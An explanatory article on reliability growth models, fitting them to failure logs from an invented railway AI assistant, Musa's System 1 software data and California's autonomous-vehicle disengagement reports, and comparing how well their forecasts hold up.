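# Reliability growth models and failure logs: predicting failures of deployed AI systems

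## Failure logs and the quantities estimated from them

A reliability growth model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, is a formula for how failures accumulate while engineers test a system and fix its defects. Analysts fit the formula to past failures and use it to estimate how many more are likely to follow. The idea goes back to 1964, when Duane found that cumulative failures of aircraft accessories under development, plotted against cumulative test time, made a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales (National Research Council, *Reliability Growth*, 2015). Models for software under repair followed in the 1970s, and statisticians have since tried the same methods on self-driving cars, image classifiers and language models.

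The data for a reliability growth model come from a failure log, a dated record of failures. Below is an invented log for a railway company's AI assistant, which answers passengers' questions.

| Month | Version | Conversations | Failures | Commonest failure | Repair at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.0 | 1,000 | 10 | Fares from last year's price list | New price list |
| February | 1.1 | 3,000 | 10 | Sunday trains offered for a weekday | Correction to date handling |
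| March | 1.2 | 5,000 | 10 | Refunds promised against the rules | Retraining on the refund rules |
| April | 2.0 | 2,000 | 10 | Invented platform numbers | None yet |

A constant number of failures per month can hide large changes in the failure rate. Suppose an assistant fails ten times a month for four months, but the number of conversations varies, so the rate is 10 failures per thousand conversations in January, 3.3 in February, 2 in March and 5 in April. By March the rate has fallen to a fifth of its January value, and in April it more than doubles. A falling count can also mislead. Five failures in a month with 500 conversations is half of January's count, but the rate is the same.

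Estimating a failure rate from a log also requires the exposure, which is the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. Its unit depends on the system. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest miles for a self-driving car and the number of calls for an algorithm inside a larger product. For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add task-hours and tool calls. The choice of unit affects whether the rate changes when usage does. If passengers start asking six questions per conversation instead of three, failures per conversation will roughly double while failures per answer stay the same.

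### Faults, failures and patterns of use

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service departs from correct service, and a fault as its presumed cause, which lies dormant until something activates it. The railway assistant's outdated price list is a fault, and each answer that gives a passenger an old fare is a failure. The paper also counts it as a failure when a system follows an inadequate specification, so someone has to write down what the system must do before anyone can count failures. For the railway assistant, a failure is any answer that contradicts the published timetable, fares or refund rules.

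Ten failures may come from one fault or from ten, and the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

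How often a fault strikes depends on what people ask. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs, tasks or conditions that the system meets in use, and in the simplest case the chance of failure on the next request is a weighted sum over kinds of request:

P(failure) = Σ (share of requests of kind x) × (probability of failure on kind x)

Two groups of users can therefore run identical software and experience different reliability, which is the point of Zhao's title.

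Predicting failures of conventional software requires probabilities, even though the software does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, names two sources of uncertainty: which inputs will trigger a failure, and which inputs will arrive. This uncertainty is part of the problem rather than a defect of the method because, as Littlewood and Strigini (2000) point out in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, engineers who knew which untried inputs would fail could use that knowledge to fix the faults.

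### From a log to a probability

The two main quantities estimated from a failure log are the mean value function, m(t), and the failure intensity, λ(t). The mean value function is the expected cumulative number of failures by the time exposure reaches t. The failure intensity is the slope of m(t), or the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at t.

In the simplest model, failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. This is the constant-rate (or homogeneous) Poisson process, and over the next s units of exposure it gives

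P(k failures) = (λs)^k × exp(−λs) / k!

Setting k to zero gives exp(−λs), the probability of no failure. From January to March the railway assistant had 30 failures in 9,000 conversations, or 3.33 per thousand. At that rate, the probability of no failure in the next thousand conversations would be exp(−3.33), or about 4%. This estimate is too low because the average includes January's software, which failed more often than March's.

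A nonhomogeneous Poisson process allows the rate to change as exposure accumulates. Counts in separate stretches of use remain independent Poisson variables, but the expected count between t and t + s is now m(t+s) − m(t), and so

P(no failure in the next s) = exp(−[m(t+s) − m(t)])

Using this requires a formula for m. NIST's *NHPP power law* describes a common choice, m(t) = a·t^b, which has intensity a·b·t^(b−1). When b is between 0 and 1, the intensity falls as use accumulates. If it falls because faults are found and corrected, the fall is called reliability growth. A software reliability growth model is a formula of this kind that analysts fit to the log of software under repair and then extrapolate.

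With t in thousands of conversations, a = 10 and b = 0.5 give m(t) = 10√t. This curve matches the log exactly, with 10 failures at 1,000 conversations, 20 at 4,000 and 30 at 9,000, because the data are invented. Real counts scatter, and the usual method picks the a and b that make the observed log most probable. For the next thousand conversations after March, the expected number of failures is m(10) − m(9) = 31.62 − 30 = 1.62. The chance of no failures is therefore exp(−1.62), or about 20%, five times what the constant rate gave.

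The curve predicts 3.2 failures over April's 2,000 conversations, but the log records 10. If the model still held, a count that high would occur about once in 600 such months. The problem was not visible in the first three rows, where the curve went through every point. Fitting a model to the early part of a log and comparing its forecast with the later part is called a backtest, and it is much harder to pass than a test of fit.

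The Poisson assumption can also fail less obviously, when many failures share a cause. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so a month with ten expected failures should usually have between four and sixteen. If the timetable database goes down one afternoon and forty passengers get wrong answers, the log gains forty failures that provide little more information about the assistant than one would. Such clusters can make counts vary more than a Poisson process would produce, which is called overdispersion. Zhao similarly warns that 2,000 language model responses that share users, earlier turns or a common outage can hold far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

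Pearson's φ is one measure of the excess. It is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all periods, divided by the number of periods minus the number of model parameters. A Poisson process would give a value near 1. Pan and colleagues multiply their standard errors by √φ, so a φ of 4 doubles the margin of error. They concede that this widens the interval but doesn't explain why the failures cluster.

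### Three forecasts from one log

At the end of March, the railway company might want to know how reliable its assistant is now, how reliable it will be if repairs continue, or how reliable it will be with different passengers or many more of them. People tend to treat these as one question, but the log provides much stronger evidence for some of the answers than for others.

On the fitted curve, the current intensity, at 9,000 conversations, is 10 × 0.5 / √9, or 1.67 failures per thousand conversations. If the team stops changing the software and use stays the same, the intensity should stay constant. The National Research Council notes that, under the power law, the failure rate is constant in operation after growth testing ends. The next 16,000 conversations should then produce about 27 failures.

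If repair continues as before, the curve gives m(25) − m(9) = 20 failures for the same 16,000 conversations. The difference of nearly seven failures depends entirely on repairs that nobody has made yet. Littlewood notes that a fix may not work or may introduce a new fault, and that even a perfect fix removes a fault of unknown size. The curve also shows reliability growing smoothly, although it improves in steps, only when a fix goes in.

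Specialists disagree about how far to trust extrapolations from reliability growth models. Littlewood wrote in 1996 that growth data usually yield accurate reliability measures, at least when the reliability being measured is modest, and that analysts can check this by comparing a model's earlier predictions with what later happened on the same system. The National Research Council's panel, which looked at American defence equipment, declined to support using the models for forecasting without comprehensive validation, and expected such validation to show regularly that they cannot predict "past the very near future". Both views rely on checking predictions against later failures, but they differ on how often a model will pass. Measuring that requires logs from systems whose later failures are also known.

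A change in the kind of use is harder still to account for. Suppose refund questions make up 10% of conversations and the assistant fails on one in a hundred of them. They account for 1.0 of the 1.67 failures per thousand conversations. If a strike pushes their share to 30%, the overall failure intensity rises to about 3.5 per thousand, with no change to the software. The National Research Council describes a similar problem in hardware, where engineers test a system in the cold, fix what breaks, then move to hot conditions and see reliability fall, although the system has fewer failure modes than before. Littlewood and Strigini think this problem is especially difficult for digital systems, because failure-free operation in one context usually does not justify a claim about another, similar one.

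If the usage profile stays the same, the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the number of conversations. At 500,000 conversations a month, 1.67 failures per thousand becomes about 830 failures. Larger scale also exposes faults too rare to have appeared in the log. A fault that causes a failure once in 100,000 conversations had a 91% chance of not appearing in the first 9,000, but at the new volume it would cause about five failures a month. If those failures stranded passengers overnight, they would matter far more than the 830.

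### Retraining, drift and disputed answers

These methods were developed for equipment and conventional programs. Pan and colleagues argue that they also apply to AI systems if some terms are defined more broadly. Repair then includes retraining the model, revising its policy or tightening the controls on what it may do. The system's software version, its tools and the document collection it draws on become covariates, which are recorded conditions that the reliability model uses to explain the failure intensity.

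Retraining can reasonably be called a repair, but it adjusts parameters that affect every answer, whereas a correction to date handling changes a few lines of code. Retraining that stops the refund promises can therefore cause the system to invent platform numbers, as happened in April. Conventional fixes introduce new faults too (Littlewood calls this common), so the difference is one of degree, but it weakens the case for fitting one smooth curve across versions 1.2 and 2.0.

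An AI system's failure rate may also have a floor. Hong and colleagues argue that a learned algorithm may contain errors that no repair removes, so they doubt that AI approaches perfection as testing continues, as software does in many classical models. They point to a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen that adds two independent Poisson processes, one with a falling rate and one with a constant rate. If the constant rate is one failure per thousand conversations, the chance of a thousand conversations without a failure cannot exceed exp(−1), or about 37%, however much the system is repaired.

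Inputs also drift. A new timetable or a holiday season changes what passengers ask, and an assistant trained on last year's questions can get worse even if its software does not change. The software may also change. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of the ChatGPT service only months apart. A company that builds on someone else's model can receive a new version without having made any repair itself.

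The main difficulty in checking the failure count is disagreement over what counts as a failure. People may disagree, for example, about whether it is wrong to tell a passenger that a train is "usually on time". Zhao distinguishes the failure from the oracle, the procedure that decides whether a failure occurred, and oracles make mistakes. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong answers in one month and 40% in the next, the recorded intensity halves and the log appears to show reliability growth that never took place. This is a realistic concern. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that Zhao describes, language models adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, and human participants overlooked some of the errors.

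Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the question to a person. Both cases are disputed, and a passenger might score them the opposite way. Either set of rules can produce a usable log if it stays the same from month to month.

### What a reliability claim has to state

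According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions it covers and documented evidence. The evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially unchanged, so it may no longer apply after a change of model, document collection or tools. "The assistant is 99.8% reliable" lacks all three elements. "Version 1.2 contradicted the published timetable, fares or refund rules 10 times in 5,000 conversations with passengers in March" comes closer, though it still lacks a margin of error.

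Zhao gives a fuller example, with hypothetical numbers, for a customer-support system that handles billing disputes. The unit is one conversation. Only failures at or above a stated severity count, such as materially incorrect advice or disclosure of private account details. The claim covers one version of the system and one population of customers, and the company accepts the system only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure probability is below 2.5%. The estimate is 1.8% and the bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance, even though the true probability may well be below 2.5%.

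## Fitting growth models to a conventional software failure log

In the 1970s John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, collected failure logs from more than a dozen software projects. One log, System 1, has since become a standard test case for reliability growth models. It records 136 failures of a real-time command and control program. According to *Software failure data*, the documentation for a collection of Musa's logs, the program had 21,700 instructions and failed during both system testing and operation.

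Musa measured exposure in execution time, the seconds the processor spent running the program, so idle time does not count. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, lists the gap before each failure. The first gap is 3 seconds, the last is 4,116, and the total is 88,682 seconds, or just under 25 hours. The first 68 failures occurred in the first 15,277 seconds, and the other 68 in the remaining 73,405.

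### Testing for a trend

Before fitting a growth model, an analyst should check that there is growth to fit. The Laplace test does this with very little arithmetic. If the failure rate is constant, failures scatter evenly over the observation period, and their average time should be close to the midpoint. If the rate is falling, they bunch towards the start. For k failures with average time t̄ in a period of length T, the test statistic is

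U = (t̄ − T/2) / (T / √(12k))

If the failure rate is constant, U approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. A negative value suggests that the rate is falling. When a log ends at a failure, as System 1's does, the analyst leaves that failure out of the calculation because it defines the end of the period.

The other 135 failures of System 1 occurred at an average time of 24,276 seconds. The midpoint is 44,341 seconds and the standard error is 2,203, so U = −9.1, which is too far from zero to be chance. The last 36 failures, tested as a separate period, give U = −3.2, so the failure rate was still falling late in the log.

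Skipping this step can make the fit fail. Abdel-Ghaly reports a result by Littlewood and Verrall for the Jelinski-Moranda model, which the next part describes. If a straight line fitted to the gaps between failures, in order, does not slope upwards, the best estimate of the number of faults in the program is infinite. The model then reduces to a constant failure rate that repairs do not change. However, the Laplace test does not show why a rate fell, and a team that switches to easier tests halfway through will produce a negative U without fixing anything.

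### Four growth formulas

The Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972 is one of the earliest reliability growth models for software. It assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures independently at the same rate φ, and that engineers immediately and permanently remove a fault the first time it causes a failure. After i failures, the failure intensity is therefore (N − i)φ, so it falls by φ with each failure.

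The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 replaces the stepwise failure rate with a smooth curve. Abdel-Ghaly derives it by treating the initial number of faults as a Poisson variable with mean a, instead of a fixed number. The failures then form a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, and the parameter b plays the role of φ.

The Musa-Okumoto model is also a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, but it doesn't assume a fixed number of faults. Its main assumption is that failure intensity declines exponentially with the expected number of failures so far (Merkel, 2018, *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*). If the decay parameter θ is 0.02, each failure and its repair lower the intensity by about 2% of its current value. Early repairs therefore lower it more than late ones, as they would if the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to be found first.

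The power law comes from the straight line that Duane saw on logarithmic paper. Crow later added the Poisson assumption, and the resulting model is often called Crow-AMSAA, after the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. Its intensity is infinite at the start, unlike that of any real system. Abdel-Ghaly considers this a minor disadvantage if the model is used only over a finite interval.

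| Model | Expected failures by t | Failure intensity | Failures in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | N(1 − e^(−φt)) | (N − i)φ after i failures | N |
| Goel-Okumoto | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | ab·e^(−bt) | a, on average |
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ)·ln(1 + λ₀θt) | λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt) | No limit |
| Power law | a·t^b | ab·t^(b−1) | No limit |

The last column matters most for forecasting. The program eventually runs out of faults under the first two models, but under the other two it keeps failing, though less and less often.

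All four curves are steepest at the beginning, provided the power law's b is below 1. Some logs instead start slowly, speed up and then flatten, forming an S. Merkel attributes this shape to testing that becomes more effective over time, so failures arrive faster for a while even though the program is improving. The Gompertz curve, m(t) = a·k^(b^t) with b and k between 0 and 1, is a common choice for such logs. Its ceiling a is hard to estimate early in the S because the estimate depends on where the curve bends, and the bend hasn't happened yet.

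### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Making the observed log as probable as possible requires a formula for that probability, which is called the likelihood. If the log gives exact failure times t₁ to tₙ and observation ends at T, the likelihood for any nonhomogeneous Poisson process is

L = λ(t₁) × λ(t₂) × … × λ(tₙ) × exp(−m(T))

The intensities reward a curve for being high where failures occurred. The exponential penalises it for being high everywhere else.

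Many logs give only counts per week or month. Each count nⱼ is then a Poisson variable with mean Δⱼ = m(tⱼ) − m(tⱼ₋₁), and the likelihood is the product over all periods of

Δⱼ^nⱼ × exp(−Δⱼ) / nⱼ!

This works for any of the Poisson models above. Abdel-Ghaly regrouped System 1 this way into 55 periods, 1,000 seconds long at first and 2,000 seconds later. The first four failure counts are 15, 5, 4 and 3. Grouping discards the order of events inside each period, which loses little information if the rate barely changes there. It loses more in the first 1,000 seconds of this log, when the rate was falling fastest.

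Some analysts instead fit the cumulative counts by least squares, as Merkel did for self-driving cars. This is easy to do, but each cumulative count includes all earlier failures, so a month with unusually many failures raises every later count. The errors are therefore not independent, and margins of error that assume they are will usually be too narrow.

For most models a computer has to search for the best parameters. The Goel-Okumoto estimates, for example, satisfy a = n / (1 − e^(−bT)), with b found numerically from

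n/b = Σtᵢ + nT / (e^(bT) − 1)

The power law needs no search. Setting the derivatives of its log-likelihood to zero gives

b = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ) and a = n / T^b

The first 100 failures of System 1 took 42,015 seconds, and the logarithms add up to 192.6. That gives b = 0.519 and a = 0.398.

### Forecasting the last 36 failures

Suppose an analyst had stopped at failure 100 and wanted to predict the number of failures in the next 46,667 seconds. The log records 36. The forecasts below come from three of the growth models, each fitted by maximum likelihood to the first 100 failures only, and from a constant rate for comparison.

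| Model | Fitted parameters (time in seconds) | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.00238 failures per second | 111 | 36 |
| Power law | a = 0.398, b = 0.519 | 47 | 36 |
| Musa-Okumoto | λ₀ = 0.0123, θ = 0.0271 | 26 | 36 |
| Goel-Okumoto | a = 107, b = 0.0000651 | 6.6 | 36 |

The constant-rate model does very badly, as expected after the trend test. The power law forecast is too high and the Musa-Okumoto forecast too low, but both errors are within two standard deviations of Poisson scatter, even without allowing for error in the parameters. The Goel-Okumoto forecast is much too low. If its curve were right, the probability of 36 or more failures would be less than one in a trillion.

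The analyst could hardly have foreseen from the fit that the forecasts would differ by a factor of seven. Compared with the Goel-Okumoto curve, the Musa-Okumoto curve makes the first 100 failures between eight and nine times as probable, and the power law makes them about twice as probable. These ratios are only mild evidence against the Goel-Okumoto curve.

The Jelinski-Moranda model has the same trouble, as Abdel-Ghaly's repeated fits to System 1 show. The estimated total number of faults was 55 after 40 failures, 77 after 60, 99 after 80, 106 after 100 and 138 after 130. The program always seemed to be nearly finished. A manager who trusted the estimate at failure 100 would have expected at most six more failures, but 36 more occurred.

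### Two curves that agree on the past

The System 1 forecasts differ partly because the fitted curves differ slightly even over the first 100 failures. To avoid that complication, suppose the Musa-Okumoto model describes an invented program with an initial intensity of 0.2 failures per hour and a decay of 0.02 per failure. The expected number of failures by 1,000 hours is 50 × ln(5) = 80.5, and the failure rate at that point is 0.2/5 = 0.04 per hour.

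A Goel-Okumoto curve with *a* of about 112 and *b* of about 0.00127 gives the same two values at 1,000 hours. The models therefore give the same expected number of failures so far and the same current reliability. Their forecasts are as follows.

| Period | Musa-Okumoto | Goel-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Next 1,000 hours | 29 failures | 23 failures |
| Next 9,000 hours | 105 failures | 32 failures |

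Over the next 1,000 hours, the two models' predictions differ by about as much as ordinary random variation, so a short backtest would often fail to tell them apart. Over 9,000 hours, the Musa-Okumoto model predicts more than three times as many failures. Under the Goel-Okumoto model, only about 32 faults remain and nearly all of them will cause failures in that time, while under the Musa-Okumoto model failures continue at a slowly declining rate.

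The curves differ just as widely on how much longer a team would need to test. Reducing the failure rate from 0.04 per hour to 0.01 takes about 1,100 more hours on the Goel-Okumoto curve and 3,750 on the Musa-Okumoto curve. The failure count and current rate at 1,000 hours don't help the team choose between these estimates.

### Scoring a series of forecasts

A bad model can do well on a single backtest by luck, so Abdel-Ghaly ran many. He fitted ten models to the first 35 gaps between failures in System 1, forecast the 36th, added the observed gap to the data, refitted the models, and repeated this to the end of the log. This gave each model 101 forecasts, each a probability distribution for the time to the next failure.

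The u-plot is one way to score the forecasts. For each forecast, the analyst calculates u, the probability that the model gave to a wait no longer than the one that occurred. After failure 100, for instance, the Jelinski-Moranda fit implied an average wait of about 2,490 seconds. The next failure came after 30 seconds, so u was about 0.012. If the forecasts are right, the u values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The u-plot compares their actual spread with an even one, and the largest vertical distance between the two (the Kolmogorov distance) measures the discrepancy.

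The Jelinski-Moranda forecasts had a distance of 0.19, too large to explain by chance. Far too many values of u were small, which means that failures kept arriving sooner than forecast and the model was too optimistic. The power law was too pessimistic, with a distance of 0.16. In forecasting the last 36 failures, the power law was also too pessimistic, and Goel-Okumoto, a close relative of Jelinski-Moranda, was too optimistic.

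A u-plot ignores the order of the forecasts, so a model that is too optimistic early and too pessimistic late can pass. Up to failure 90, 24 of the 55 Jelinski-Moranda u values were above one half, close to the 50% expected from accurate forecasts. After that, only 10 of 46 were. Abdel-Ghaly uses a second plot, the y-plot, to look for such drifts.

Passing both plots does not show that forecasts are useful. In 1983 Miller devised a deliberately crude forecaster that takes the average of the last two gaps as the expected length of the next one. Its forecasts jump about wildly and are worthless for planning, yet on System 1 they pass both plots, with smaller distances than the Jelinski-Moranda forecasts. They pass because the plots can only check whether forecasts are wrong in both directions about equally often, and these are.

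The prequential likelihood detects this. Before each failure, the model assigns a probability density to every possible gap, and afterwards the analyst takes the density at the gap that occurred. The score is the product of these densities over the whole series. Biased and erratic forecasts both score poorly because the real gaps fall in the tails of their distributions. By failure 135, the score of the Jelinski-Moranda forecasts, though they were poor, was more than a million times Miller's.

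The same score can take many failures to show which model predicts better. Abdel-Ghaly compared Jelinski-Moranda with the Littlewood-Verrall model, in which the failure rate after each repair is random. The ratio was 6.5 to 1 in favour of Jelinski-Moranda at failure 95, but more than 500 to 1 in favour of Littlewood-Verrall by failure 115.

*Recalibrating Software Reliability Models* (Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues, 1990) developed a way to correct a model that errs consistently. Let F(t) be the model's probability of a failure by time t, and let G(u) be the share of its earlier u values at or below u, smoothed into a curve. The corrected probability is G(F(t)). For example, if half of a model's past u values were below 0.3 and its next forecast is a 30% chance of failure within an hour, the corrected probability is 50%.

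The correction assumes that future bias will resemble past bias, so it would have helped little with the Jelinski-Moranda forecasts just after failure 90, when their bias changed. Abdel-Ghaly suggests that on System 1 the correction best suits models such as Littlewood-Verrall, which are too pessimistic but have a steady bias.

### Whether one model is best

Abdel-Ghaly repeated the exercise on many other logs. The table below gives the negative logarithm of the prequential likelihood for three of them. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the likelihoods differ by a factor of about 2.7. Scores are comparable only within a column. The fourth model, Littlewood's, is Jelinski-Moranda with faults of unequal size.

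| Model | System 1 (136 failures) | System B10 (86 failures) | British Aerospace (207 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | 770.3 | 466.2 | 711.0 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 768.6 | 473.9 | 711.0 |
| Power law | 765.3 | 467.8 | 714.5 |
| Littlewood | 761.4 | 465.4 | 710.9 |

On System 1, the Littlewood model beats Jelinski-Moranda by a factor of about 7,000. The two are practically tied on the aerospace log, which mixes software faults with hardware design faults. Goel-Okumoto was too optimistic on System 1 and too pessimistic on System B10, so there is no simple rule for adjusting it. The Littlewood model does well on all three logs, but its fitting routine often failed to finish normally on the second and third, which is a drawback for anyone who needs weekly forecasts.

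Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto have nearly the same average curve, but their scores on System B10 differ by more than seven points. This is why Abdel-Ghaly scores the formula, estimation and forecast as one procedure. A reasonable formula can give terrible forecasts if the estimation goes wrong.

The ranking of models also depends on what is being predicted. When Abdel-Ghaly predicted the number of failures in the next period of System 1 instead of the time to the next failure, the power law's u-plot went from one of the worst to the best of eight. He concluded that no model can be trusted to be useful everywhere. In a journal paper of the same year, he, Chan and Littlewood advised users to compare models on their own failure log and pick the one that has been forecasting it best.

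Later work has not identified a best model. Merkel cites a comparison by Ullah, Morisio and Vetrò, in which Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz fitted the histories of real development projects best out of a range of models. When Merkel tried both on vehicle data, a good fit did not carry over to forecasting, since the Gompertz fit to the first two-thirds of each log never converged. The Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a post on a software engineering blog, counts 18 models in a 1987 textbook by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto. The post says it is hard to tell whether any of them is good enough for general use, because there is too little reliability data. A sequel, *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), adds that papers in the 1970s invariably proposed a new model and checked its fit on a small dataset.

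Choosing the model that has recently predicted best is sensible, but it can fail. In the System 1 data, an analyst doing this at failure 95 would have preferred Jelinski-Moranda to Littlewood-Verrall, just before Jelinski-Moranda's predictions became badly wrong. Also, a model's success at predicting the next failure is only indirect evidence of how well it will predict the next hundred.

### Objections and replies

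The most damaging objection to the early models is that some faults cause failures more often than others, and the System 1 data support this objection. In Abdel-Ghaly's fits, the estimated rate per fault, φ, falls from 0.000199 per second after 40 failures to 0.000037 after 130. If the faults were equal, φ should have stayed the same. The faults that caused failures most often were found first, so each later repair reduced the failure rate by less. The model's predictions were too optimistic because it assumes that every repair brings the same improvement.

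Littlewood's model lets the failure rate vary between faults. Each fault's rate comes from a gamma distribution with shape α and scale parameter β, so the average rate at the start is α/β. A fault that has survived until time t probably has a low rate, and the average among survivors is α/(β + t). Later repairs therefore tend to reduce the overall failure rate by less, without any further assumption. The Musa-Okumoto model gets a similar effect more simply, by assuming that each repair cuts the overall failure rate by a fixed percentage. Both changes help a great deal on System 1.

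Repairs can also fail, or break something else. The Jelinski-Moranda model assumes that neither happens, and Merkel accepts perfect repair only as a first approximation. In the Littlewood-Verrall model, each repair draws a new failure rate from a distribution that usually shifts downwards over time. An individual draw can still be higher than the one before, so the model handles occasional bad fixes fairly well. It does not help much with a large release that changes half the program, because the gaps between failures before the release may be of little use for predicting those after it.

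Changes in test effort are harder to deal with because they distort any log kept in calendar time. One option is to replace calendar time with a better measure of use. Musa counted execution time. For vehicles, Merkel used distance, because early road testing occupied only a small and irregular part of each month, which broke the Poisson assumption for calendar time. A second option is to use S-shaped curves when testers get better at their job, and a third is to record test effort and other conditions as covariates.

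None of this corrects for the choice of tests. An hour spent looking for faults with unusual inputs is not equivalent to an hour of ordinary use, even if both take the same processor time. The Shape of Code questions how faults found in testing relate to the failures customers experience, given that managers would rather find many faults cheaply than imitate customers. The question matters commercially, since the computer maker Tandem used such models with system test data to predict remaining defects and help judge whether software was ready to ship (Wood, 1996, *Software Reliability Growth Models*).

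The standard way to make testing resemble use is to draw test inputs from the operational profile, which is a good approach when testers follow it. If they deliberately look for failures instead, the growth curve describes how fast they find them. The failure rate for customers could be much lower, or higher if customers do things that nobody tested. The System 1 log covers both testing and operation, so some of its apparent reliability growth may come from the move from one to the other.

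### A failure rate that never reaches zero

In all four models the failure intensity goes to zero if repair continues for long enough. Bastani and Chen's 1990 proposal for AI programs avoids this by adding a constant rate c. The sum of two independent Poisson processes is also a Poisson process, with

λ(t) = λ₁(t) + c and m(t) = m₁(t) + ct

where λ₁ and m₁ can come from any of the growth models above. The likelihood works exactly as before, with c as an extra parameter that cannot be negative.

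A learned system might have such a floor because the world has a large supply of unusual objects. Hong and colleagues note that a system may fail to recognise an object that was missing from its training data. Engineers can add that object and retrain, but the system may keep encountering new ones at a steady rate. Conventional programs could have a floor too, but System 1 shows no sign of one, since its failure rate was still falling over the last 36 failures.

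The constant part is hard to detect early, when it would be most useful to know about. If we add a floor of 0.005 failures per hour to the invented Goel-Okumoto program, the floor contributes 5 of about 85 expected failures in the first 1,000 hours, which is less than the ordinary scatter in the total. Over the next 9,000 hours it contributes 45 of about 77. The declining part of the failure rate stays larger than the floor until roughly hour 2,600. A team with a target of 0.004 failures per hour would never reach it, although the curve without the floor predicts that they would after about 1,800 hours of testing beyond the first 1,000.

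A slowly declining failure rate can also look like a floor. At 10,000 hours, the Musa-Okumoto program from the same example has a rate of 0.0049 per hour, which is still falling but almost identical to the floor of 0.005. Over the next 10,000 hours it should produce about 34 failures, against 50 for the program with the floor. The Poisson standard deviation of each count is six or seven failures, so even doubling the length of the log might not show which program the team has.

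## California's autonomous-vehicle disengagement reports

California has run a testing programme for self-driving cars on its public roads since 2014. A test car usually carries a safety driver, who takes over when necessary. A disengagement is any exit from autonomous mode during a test, whether the car's systems or the driver initiates it. Companies had to report their disengagements and the miles their cars had driven to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The DMV publishes the reports, which makes them one of the few public failure logs for an AI system that include exposure (in this case, miles driven).

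### What the files contain

Each report covers the twelve months from 1 December to 30 November. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), the reports give the date, location and cause of each disengagement, the car's ID number, and each car's monthly autonomous mileage. Exact dates are available only from December 2017, because companies previously gave a single count for each month. Mileage is still monthly, so Hong, Min and colleagues spread each month's miles evenly over its days.

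The disengagement reports exclude tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They also exclude driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service, so cars tend to drop out of the reports once they are good enough to carry customers.

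Test mileage can therefore fall while total driving grows. The trade publication The Robot Report gives 9,068,861 test miles for the year to November 2023, and California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4,498,066 for the following year. A year later the total was back above 9 million. Driverless testing alone fell from 3.3 million miles to 0.55 million between the first two years. The totals do not show how much of the decline came from less driving and how much from a change of permit.

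The definition of a disengagement is uncertain. Hong, Min and colleagues describe it as a failure of the technology, or a situation in which the driver has to take control to operate the car safely. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules it adopted in 2026 says the old requirement covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the narrower description would report fewer disengagements from identical driving. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

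The disengagement report series is now ending. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (28 April 2026) lists new measures, including system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Some of the new rules took effect immediately, and others follow in stages. The new counts are defined differently, so analysts cannot simply add them to the old log.

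### Adjusting for mileage

Hong, Min and colleagues studied the two years from December 2017 to November 2019. They chose the four companies with extensive road testing from the 34 that reported disengagements. The fifth column below is their event counts divided by the number of months in which each car was active.

| Company | Cars | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per car per active month | Per thousand miles |
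|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.14 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.07 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.21 | 0.593 |

The companies' ranking depends on whether exposure is measured in months or miles. A Cruise car disengaged half as often per month as a Waymo car but almost one and a half times as often per mile, because the average Waymo car drove about 1,750 miles in an active month and the average Cruise car about 615. Zoox had a quarter of Waymo's disengagements but seven times its rate.

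To build mileage into a growth model, Hong, Min and colleagues write the failure intensity of car i on day t as

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the number of miles the car drove that day, in thousands, and λ₀(t) is a baseline rate per thousand miles that all of a company's cars share. If the baseline is 0.1, a car that drives 50 miles a day should disengage about once in 200 days, and one that drives 100 miles a day about once in 100. A busy month raises the expected count without changing the baseline, so a fall in the baseline can count as reliability growth.

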